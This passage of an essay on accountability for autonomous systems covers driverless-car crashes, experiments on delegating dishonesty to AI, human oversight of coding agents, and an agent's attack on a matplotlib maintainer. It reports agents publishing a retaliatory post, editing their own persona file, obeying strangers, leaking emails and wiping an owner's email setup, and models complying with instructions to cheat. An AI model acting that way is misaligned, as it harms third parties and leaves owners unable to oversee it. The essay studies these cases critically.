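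She finds the same pattern in aviation rules. An American regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot by definition worked correctly, so only the pilot can have failed.

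Elish thinks some automated systems have no moral crumple zone. The operators of the Therac-25 escaped most of the blame, partly because the press reported the overdoses only after months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to appear just after a well-publicised accident, when few facts are available. The Tempe crash fits this pattern well. Within about a week of it, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the driver.

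### The case against the driver

The obvious reply is that Vasquez failed in a clear duty. She had completed three weeks of training, and Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, and would probably have avoided her or hit her at a lower speed. Unlike the Air France pilots, who were struggling with contradictory warnings, Vasquez had a clear view and a working brake. Elish, writing before the NTSB's final report, left open the possibility that Vasquez had been looking at the test system's screen, but the report ruled that out.

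This reply succeeds on the question of Vasquez's own blame. Elish's definition requires the operator to have had little control, and Vasquez could probably have saved Herzberg's life by watching the road.

But people predictably fail at some duties, even when the duties are clear. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means monitoring a machine poorly because it so rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Laboratory studies have found the same tendency, as the next section describes. Uber also had evidence from its own staff. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

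On Thompson's view of executives, Uber's managers were at fault for making one unwatched person the last safeguard in a car whose emergency brakes they had switched off. They did not need to foresee what Vasquez in particular would do, because they knew that lapses like hers were likely. Her guilt does not reduce theirs, just as Kiener holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole crash.

The Tempe crash resembles a moral crumple zone mainly in who was punished. Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges, though the people who designed her job had also made the death more likely. This may be partly because her conduct was easier to prove, since a video showed what she did, while the decisions at Uber involved many people. There was no responsibility gap, because there were people who could fairly be blamed. The crash gives more support to the argument from abdicated judgement, since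 Vasquez had stopped supervising the car, which was the one thing she was there to do.

### No one in the driver's seat

Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving car project. According to Elish, Google changed direction after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which a car drives itself until something difficult happens and then needs a person to take over. Waymo's taxis have no driver who could take over or receive a traffic ticket.

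California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). When a driverless car commits a moving violation, the police can send the manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance". The announcement mentions no fine for such violations. As a stronger sanction, the DMV can use its power over permits to limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. The rules also require companies to report system failures and hard braking, and to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Some provisions take effect in stages.

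The department soon used its power over permits. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that another motorist filmed the incident. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and announced the ban six days later. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) adds that the order covers Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and commercial operation.

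These were not the first such incidents. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. It later resumed the rides, but its corrections had not solved the problem. To return to the freeways, it must prove to the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

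Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody was hurt near Burlingame. It also stopped freeway rides in the other states where it offered them, although the ban applies only in California. A single order to Waymo took its whole fleet off the state's freeways. If a dozen human drivers had entered those work zones, the police would have had to deal with each of them separately, and the next driver would have learned nothing from their mistakes.

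### What Waymo's injury figures show

Waymo defends its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and claims that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This comparison has the strength of counting every crash a car is involved in, whoever caused it. Google used to publish accident records in which it blamed other drivers for nearly all of its test cars' crashes. Elish noticed that many were rear-end collisions and suggested that the cars may have driven in ways that drivers behind them did not expect. In that case the other drivers would be the moral crumple zone. Uber's test cars had a similar record before Tempe, with other vehicles hitting them from behind in 25 of 37 crashes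 and incidents.

Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable and on how many of their minor crashes go unreported. The comparison provides little evidence about deaths. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so 270 million miles of average human driving would result in only three or four. An overall average also does not show how the cars behave in freeway work zones. A car that enters a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count, however much it endangers the workers there.

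The figures are a good reason to allow the taxis to operate, but like Arkin's claim about humane robots, they do not establish who is accountable for the harm that still occurs.

### One company left to answer

The four questions from the refund case give the following results:

| Party | Identifiable? | Could foresee and prevent? | Must explain? | Consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in Tempe | Yes | Yes, by watching the road | To the police and the court | Conviction and probation |
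| Uber | Yes | Yes, by checking on its drivers and keeping Volvo's brakes on | To investigators, after the crash | A settlement and a suspension in Arizona, but no criminal charge |
| Waymo, for the freeway incidents | Yes | Yes, after more than a dozen earlier incursions | To the DMV and the federal regulator | A freeway ban and a recall |

Waymo does at least as well on accountability as Uber did, even though its cars have no human supervisor. Waymo cannot blame a driver for not watching, so accountability falls entirely on the company. This counts against the claim that greater autonomy always makes it less clear who is accountable.

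The comparison is limited because the cases differ in more than whether a driver was present. Herzberg died, while the freeway incidents led to no reported injuries, and California in 2026 had far stricter rules than Arizona in 2018. Arizona also acted against Uber quickly even though there was a driver to blame. The lack of a driver probably helped direct attention to Waymo, but much of that attention was due to the permit system.

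A drawback of removing the human supervisor is that if a driverless taxi kills someone, the family may never find a person who deserves the blame, even if the company explains what happened, pays and loses its permit. The problem of many hands remains inside the company. The driverless car industry also still uses people, since California's new rules set standards for remote drivers and assistants. One of these workers could become the next moral crumple zone if a company gave them only a few seconds to advise a car they could barely see.

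For a company to be truly answerable for its cars, the state must, among other things, be able to withdraw something the company needs. In California, Waymo needs a DMV permit to run driverless cars and must meet separate requirements from the state's utilities commission to charge fares (CPUC 2026). The threat of losing a permit is credible because Waymo's former rival Cruise lost its permits both to operate commercially and to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly committee paper. The same paper describes Waymo as the only company with a driverless deployment permit. That may make officials more reluctant to revoke the permit as more people rely on the service.

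Investigators also need records that the company cannot edit or withhold, especially when the car has no driver who could contradict the company's account. In 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman about 20 feet after another driver knocked her into its path. The DMV said that Cruise had not at first shown it the full video, and Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report. In Tempe, the NTSB could check Uber's data against separate recordings from Volvo's equipment.

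The owner must also be able to pay compensation. Waymo can, because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. A start-up with forty cars might go bankrupt after one bad crash, and the threat of losing its permit would not deter a company that was about to close. Regulators can deal with this by requiring insurance before the cars go on the road.

Waymo develops the software, decides where to use it and runs the taxis. But suppose a family bought a driverless car from one firm, with software from another, and ignored a safety update. After a crash, there would be no driver to hold responsible, and the family and the two firms could each blame the others.

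## Experiments on what people do when they delegate to machines

The argument from abdicated judgement depends on the claim that people tend to stop weighing the decisions they hand over. The safety driver in Tempe had stopped watching the road, but one case cannot establish a general tendency. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this claim in the laboratory, and there are now also figures on how programmers supervise the coding agents they use at work.

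### Asking a machine to lie

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would use a machine to profit from a lie. In the first study, 597 Americans each saw ten die rolls on a screen. For each roll, they earned the reported number in cents. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had to instruct a simple program to do it, using a method the researchers assigned at random.

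| Who reports | What the participant does | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | 95% |
| A program that follows rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learns from examples | Picks an honest, a partly dishonest or a wholly dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

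In a second study, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a program could choose to report for themselves instead. About half delegated, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Someone who writes the rule "if I roll a 1, report a 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns the dial to profit does not, even though lying is the only way to earn more in this game. Köbis and colleagues explain the difference by the discomfort people feel when they see themselves as dishonest, or when others do. A vague goal lets people get the money without explicitly asking for a lie.

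Outside the laboratory, the excuse is more believable because most goals can be reached honestly. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, Nils Köbis gives the example of a tax tool that under-reports a person's income because it is "following your goals". Similarly, a shop owner who tells her refund agent to cut costs might be surprised to learn that it has been rejecting valid claims. On Thompson's view of executives, her surprise does not excuse her if such refusals were probable.

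The figure of 15% somewhat overstates the lying, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as cheating, even a single notch on a seven-notch dial. The main results held when they compared the reported numbers instead. A more serious limit is that nobody in these two studies gave a vague goal to a human assistant. A manager who tells a salesman to hit his target without asking how has the same kind of deniability, so the studies cannot show that the effect is specific to machines.

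A third study made that comparison in ordinary language by having 390 people write instructions for both a human and a language model. They reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate for explicit rules. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from the model than from the human. Most agents in use today take their instructions in sentences, so this result is a better guide to them than the dial result. Although a sentence can be as vague as a dial setting, these participants took advantage of that much less.

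The models followed instructions to cheat far more often than people did. In the die game and a similar game about declaring income for tax, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they were paid to follow instructions. The four models tested, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied with about 95% of such requests in the die game and 60% in the tax game. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced the models' compliance most. These models are now old, and current ones may comply at different rates. But an obedient machine lets a dishonest boss delegate cheating without needing a second person to go along with it.

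These experiments support a slightly different worry from the one about abdication. A person who turns the dial to profit still weighs the decision but has found a more comfortable way to do something wrong. It also remains clear who is accountable, since the dial setting or the written instruction can be kept as evidence. After trying the task with and without delegation, 74% of participants in the later studies said they would rather do it themselves next time.

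Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this for a game in which group members must each give up some money to avert a loss that would hit them all. One possible reason for the difference is that selfish players in that game may lose money along with everyone else, while lying about a die roll does the liar no harm. If so, the effect of delegating depends a good deal on the incentives.

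### Whether the machine takes the blame

People might also delegate to a machine because they expect others to treat them more leniently if it fails. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with 149 participants at a German university. Each solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would decide another participant's pay. The agent was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Everyone then stated how much they would add to or take from the pay of the person who had made this choice for them, depending on whether that person had delegated and on the outcome.

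When an algorithm failed, the person who had delegated to it received an average of 12.96 units, compared with 8.53 for someone whose own work had failed. At ten euro cents per unit, the difference was about 44 cents, and it was statistically significant (p = 0.041). When the agent was human, the averages were 8.26 units for people who had delegated and 7.29 for those whose own work had failed, and the difference was not significant.

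Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people to evade punishment. This requires that delegating to a machine reduce punishment more than delegating to a person does, but they report no test of that difference. Their figures imply a difference of about 3.5 units, with a standard error of roughly 2.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Participants did not exploit the supposed advantage either, since the shares who delegated to the algorithm (56%) and to a person (46%) did not differ significantly. Those who delegated were mostly people who doubted their own answers.

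Other studies found that involving a machine can either reduce or increase the blame people receive. Feier and colleagues cite experiments by Yochanan Bigman and others, in which people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible for it than when a person was. Daniel Shank and others found that people who monitor an AI system are blamed less for wrongdoing than people who work without one. But *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) found that observers held selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's, although they punished both equally. These findings are compatible because someone who takes advice still makes the decision, unlike someone who delegates it.

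There is even less evidence that people feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine. Strobel and Kirchkamp tested this with a dictator game, in which one side divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. People who shared the decision with a machine did not report significantly less responsibility or guilt than people who shared it with another person. They also made slightly fewer selfish choices, though that may have been chance. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about moral emotions after each study and found no clear pattern.

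These experiments measure how strangers react to a small loss when they know nothing about contracts, warnings or earlier failures. A tribunal hears about those things, and the one in the Air Canada case rejected the airline's attempt to blame its chatbot. The experiments are more relevant to public opinion just after an accident, when few facts are known.

### Why supervisors miss errors

Psychologists studied how people supervise machines long before language models existed. They call the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself "automation bias". It produces two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the supervisor misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, the supervisor follows the machine's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

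In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people do a simulated flying task. Those with a computer aid that was usually right missed events that people without it noticed on the instruments. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such studies in 2010 and found this bias in experts as well as beginners. Training and instructions did not prevent it.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) discusses this research and examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable while shifting accountability onto frontline staff. He also considers judges who override risk scores. People can err by overriding an algorithm as well as by deferring to it, so a judge who often disagrees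 with the scores is not necessarily exercising better judgement.

Green wants institutions to oversee algorithms. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its staff can supervise it, and submit both for public review before starting. This puts part of the blame for abdication on whoever designed the supervisor's job, as with Uber's managers. If people supervise badly, that is also a problem for critics of autonomous agents, because a law that puts a person in charge of every decision may make little difference to the decisions.

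People sometimes trust machines too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people sometimes preferred a human forecaster even after seeing an algorithm do better. Gogoll and Uhl found that people were especially unwilling to give algorithms a task that affected somebody else's pay. These studies measured whether people choose to use a machine, whereas studies of automation bias measure how carefully people check one they already use. Someone who is reluctant to delegate a task could therefore still fail to check the machine's work carefully after delegating it.

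### Overseeing language-model agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people check software agents. Pattie Maes, who defended such agents against Shneiderman in 1997, was one of the researchers. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it had an error that made an automatic check fail, and in the rest it had an error that the check did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

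Participants found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Better programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

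The results also suggest that people's attention can recover. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. A failed check seemed to have a much shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases came from six people.

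Hidden errors are probably rarer in real work than in this experiment, and these participants had nothing to lose by missing one. Some may have decided that a laboratory exercise wasn't worth ten minutes, but that wouldn't explain why they were so confident.

A much larger test concerned agents' actions rather than their writing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before most actions. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and at some point replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who saw it after fifty or more requests.

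Anthropic used this result to justify asking users for permission less often, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command could not damage anything of their own. Still, the decline over a session is what we would expect from automation bias, and a developer who knows these numbers has little reason to treat a user's click as a reliable safeguard.

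Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, looked at 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

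- People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the seven.
- A second group saw only the actions that a model had picked out for review, which included all seven, and allowed 46%.
- A third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

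All three groups said they felt in control. Most participants in the third group put off the decision and then said yes, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will exercise judgement in advance. However, Yan recruited some of that group separately, which makes the comparison less certain.

It is also unclear how many of these approvals were mistakes. In the group that approved everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many travellers would be glad of that call, and agreeing to a useful extra is a use of judgement. The 12 who let it read private messages are harder to defend, because nothing in the task called for it.

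### What programmers let their agents do

Most studies of human oversight either use artificial checking tasks or contain no data, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Companies that sell agents can observe everyday use, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions of experience, the share was more than 40%.

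The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks these users have stopped approving each step and now watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong, so they "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight".

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still ran without interruption. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and most of those probably didn't need interrupting. The data also compare people at different stages of use, so they may partly reflect who keeps using the agent, since users who distrusted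 it from the start may have given up long before their 750th session.

People's reasons for stepping in are more informative than the rate at which they do it. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Similarly, of the 203 developers Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users seem to be supervising the quality of the work. Interrupting an agent works for this, because an agent that has misunderstood its task can start again, but it is little use against a command that deletes a database in a second.

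The survey also found that developers who were careful about one part of using an agent were often not careful about another. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. This was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not make up for it with extra safeguards. Wu and colleagues surveyed volunteers and relied on self-reports, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

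Some of this unevenness is sensible. In the same survey, 36% often let an agent use the internet or outside services without close review, but only 21% let it read passwords and other sensitive files that way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people review risky actions and important tasks more closely, but that trust and time pressure also affect how closely they look. They warn that someone who keeps approving an agent's actions may be tired rather than satisfied.

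Approval requests often give the user little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Since the study collected only failures, it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

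### When automatic approval is abdication

Whether automatic approval amounts to abdication depends on what the user decided beforehand. A programmer who gives an agent a copy of her files, keeps it away from passwords and reads the result has considered the risks and moved her attention to where it is useful. This is close to what Kuflik meant by reviewing a computer's work periodically. If she turns off approval requests because they annoy her, while the agent has access to the company's only copy of its customer records, she has stopped weighing a decision she is still responsible for. Both cases appear in the usage figures as automatic approval.

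According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before it starts. This hints that people have not given up judging altogether. Most actions are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. A plan is something people can understand and disagree with. The evidence therefore supports the empirical premise better when people give many small approvals than when they give a few large ones.

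Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have run in a mode where a second program checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. When given the commands the testers had seen, this program blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also found less serious unintended harm in sessions that used this mode than in sessions where users approved actions manually. However, it looked only at sessions its safety systems had already flagged, and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

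The change moves part of the decision from the user to the developer. If a harmful command gets through, Anthropic can no longer say that a person approved it, and anyone it harms can ask the company why its program allowed it. As with Waymo's taxis, removing a weak human check may make it clearer who should answer for the harm. But Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and 86% of its testers failed at that kind of check.

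## An agent with no known operator: the attack on a software volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib. Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing graphs that people download about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh had nobody to question about the attack, whereas someone harmed by Claude Code can at least question Anthropic.

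### A rejected contribution

The agent, MJ Rathbun, had an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools, online accounts and a lasting memory. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes people giving such agents a personality and letting them act on the internet with little oversight.

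Around 10 February, the agent offered matplotlib a small change meant to make it run faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the project accepts new code only from people who can show that they understand it. He had also set this task aside for beginners. In a second post, he explained that describing the task took him longer than doing it would have, but he wanted a new contributor to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the change was not worth making.

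On 11 February, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It linked to the post in a comment on the rejected request, writing "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2026). A follow-up post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), listed next steps, including checking whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and collecting incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

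About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its post rather than his, but the harm to him was limited. When Weiss asked him about damages in an interview that March, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said he did not think the post was libellous. He knew what an OpenClaw agent was and could publish a reply within a day. He worried more about people who would not understand what had happened to them.

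### Who ran the agent

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder, the operator denied commissioning the post or reading it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh.

In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the changes and blog often about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" but kept it running for six more days.

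OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" if it was right, and not to be an asshole. The file contained no instructions to attack anyone and none of the tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared.

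Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is that the account was publicly active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. This makes it very likely that a program was running the account, but the operator could have sent it an instruction at any point. Willison also thought that an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, and added that prompting one to do it would be trivial. Most of the other evidence comes from the operator, whose claims nobody can check and who had good reason to play down their own part.

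If the operator ordered the attack, they are to blame for harassment. If they did not, they are still to blame for a lesser fault: they let an agent publish whatever it wrote about real people, told it not to ask first, and left it running after they knew what it had done. On Thompson's view of executives, they need not have foreseen this particular post to be at fault if something like it was probable. Somebody is at fault in each of Shambaugh's scenarios, so the case is not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described.

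### No name to start from

The case fails at the first of the four questions from the refund example, whether anyone can identify the party. The operator explained only what they chose to. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. Nobody could make the operator explain the six-day delay or face any consequences for it, so there was no accountability in Bovens's sense.

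Shambaugh told Weiss that to find the operator, someone would have to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then subpoena Google, and then perhaps keep tracing from there. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 1373*, lists both the deployer and the language model as unknown. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

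The unpredictability of AI is a separate problem from Shambaugh's difficulty in finding the agent's operator. If someone wrote a ten-line program that posted the same insult about him at nine every morning from an anonymous account, the program would be perfectly predictable, but he would still have nobody to ask about it. Everyone knows which company to ask about a Waymo taxi, even though no one can predict everything it will do. Making the agent more predictable would not have helped Shambaugh find its operator, and neither would requiring a person to approve every post, if that person could remain anonymous.

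The same week, the technology site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotations from Shambaugh that a reporter's AI tool had made up. Ars Technica retracted the article and admitted what had happened, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh calls this an example of the system working, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with. Software had produced falsehoods about him in both cases, but only the article had a publisher and a named author.

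Anonymous abuse is much older than AI, but the agent's autonomy probably makes it worse. Shambaugh points out that one malicious person used to be able to ruin a few lives at a time, whereas one person with a hundred agents could reach thousands. Careless operators are also a new problem. The writer of a poison-pen letter knows he wrote it, but someone who never reads what their agent publishes may not know they have anything to answer for.

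### What the open-source projects did

Open-source projects let strangers contribute code, so they had to decide what to do about agents before most other organisations did. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares the policies of six projects and foundations, using public records up to 7 May 2026.

| Project or foundation | What it asks of people who use AI | Rule on autonomous agents |
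|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | Understand the change and explain why it is right | Banned; it may ban or report users who do harm |
| LLVM (tools for building compilers) | Read everything first, label it, and answer reviewers' questions without the AI's help | Banned |
| SymPy (a mathematics library) | Understand and defend the code | None |
| OpenInfra | Label the code, understand it and keep a person involved | None |
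| Apache | Preferably label the code; check its licensing | None |
| Linux Foundation | Check licences and copyright | None |

The four policies without a rule on agents make "the contributor" responsible and do not cover cases where no person is contributing. SymPy discovered this within days. It had adopted its policy in January, and the same agent sent it code in February. SymPy's contributors recognised the account and rejected the code, but one of them wrote on the project's mailing list that the policy assumed a human operator, and that with an agent "no human will be held accountable". Manita proposed amending the policy and adding a checkbox for contributors to confirm that a person had checked the work. SymPy closed the proposal in March without adopting it.

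Manita and Amari rate matplotlib's enforcement highest, and its ban kept the agent's code out. But the ban could not prevent the attack, which was a response to it. Banning an account is also a weak penalty when its owner can open another in a few minutes. Among the policies and regulations they compared, Manita and Amari found none that deals with an agent publishing attacks on people who are not its users.

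LLVM's rule does more for accountability because it requires contributors to answer questions about their code without the AI's help. A contributor must therefore be a person who has thought about the code, so the rule also protects judgement. However, a reviewer who only exchanges messages with the contributor cannot be sure that no AI is helping. The rule also lets contributors use pseudonyms, as many volunteers do, which is enough for discussing code but not for a lawsuit.

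### Agents that obey strangers

Even when everyone knows who owns an agent, it may be acting for someone else. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and broad control of the computers they ran on. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents carried out most requests from people who did not own them, and refused mainly those that looked openly suspicious. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine, none of which concerned him.

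In another test, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret from its owner and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset its whole email setup, and did so after she agreed twice. Its owner knew nothing about this and had to set up the email again. The secret remained on the email company's server.

Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the woman who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access, or the company that trained the model. They conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". They were looking for examples of failure and did not measure how common such failures are.

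The study's conclusion seems too pessimistic about attribution in this example. The researcher pressed for the deletion and approved a drastic step on a system that was not hers, so outside an experiment she would bear much of the blame. The owner could have limited whom the agent obeyed. Several people may share the responsibility, but all of them can be identified, so this is an ordinary case of the problem of many hands. The study does show that finding an agent's owner may not be enough to identify the person who gave the order.

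### Identifiers, signatures and logs

After the attack, Shambaugh called for rules that would identify agents, make their ownership traceable and hold operators liable, and said platforms should have to enforce them. The same month, NIST, the American standards agency, announced an initiative that has agent identity among its priorities.

The simplest proposal is an identifier that marks an account as an agent's. Manita and Amari want platforms to flag such accounts and to let users report an "autonomous agent" as a separate category. But MJ Rathbun already had a name and a website, and openly presented itself as an agent. To help Shambaugh, an identifier would have to be traceable to a person. This could be done without publishing the person's name, just as the police can use a number plate to find a car's owner but other drivers can't. That would matter to volunteers with good reasons for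 staying anonymous.

Signed delegation goes further by recording what the person allowed. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A person proves their identity to a platform and registers a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check.
2. The person signs a statement of what the agent may do, where, and until when.
3. The agent attaches this statement to everything it submits.
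4. The receiving site checks the signature and refuses anything that the statement does not cover.

In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, describes a similar arrangement without the cryptography. He wants a publicly named "human-of-record" to set limits on what an agent may do, have an absolute right to stop it, and remain answerable even if it exceeds those limits.

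A signature proves only that someone used the key. The key may have been stolen, and the person who signs may not control the agent. The signed permission may also be too broad. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to blog about its work, and a signed statement in those words would arguably have covered the attack. If the agent obeys strangers, as those in *Agents of Chaos* did, the signature will identify someone who did not give the order, though it still gives investigators a place to start.

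Logs could then show who did give it. Shneiderman had asked for them in 2007, and Shambaugh relied on one when he reconstructed the agent's 59 hours of activity. That log came from GitHub and did not include the operator's private messages, which he most needed to see. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a stronger kind of log for groups of machines that work together. Every message carries its author's signature and cites the messages that prompted it, and the system seals them all into a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. The guarantees hold only if no one steals a key and all instructions pass through the recorded channel. An operator who wanted to hide an order could send it another way or not install the system.

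All three repairs are weak against someone who wants to avoid them. OpenClaw is open source and can run open-source models, so, as Shambaugh told Weiss, no central body can impose safeguards on such a person. The sites that agents use could do more. GitHub hosted the agent's account and its blog, and it could refuse to host agents without a registered owner. An operator might then pass the agent off as a human or move the blog elsewhere. The rule would work best on people like this operator, who seems to have been careless and had set up the agent to contribute on GitHub.

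### Making the agent a legal person

Another proposal is to let the injured person sue the agent itself. A legal person is anything, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a similar status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots.

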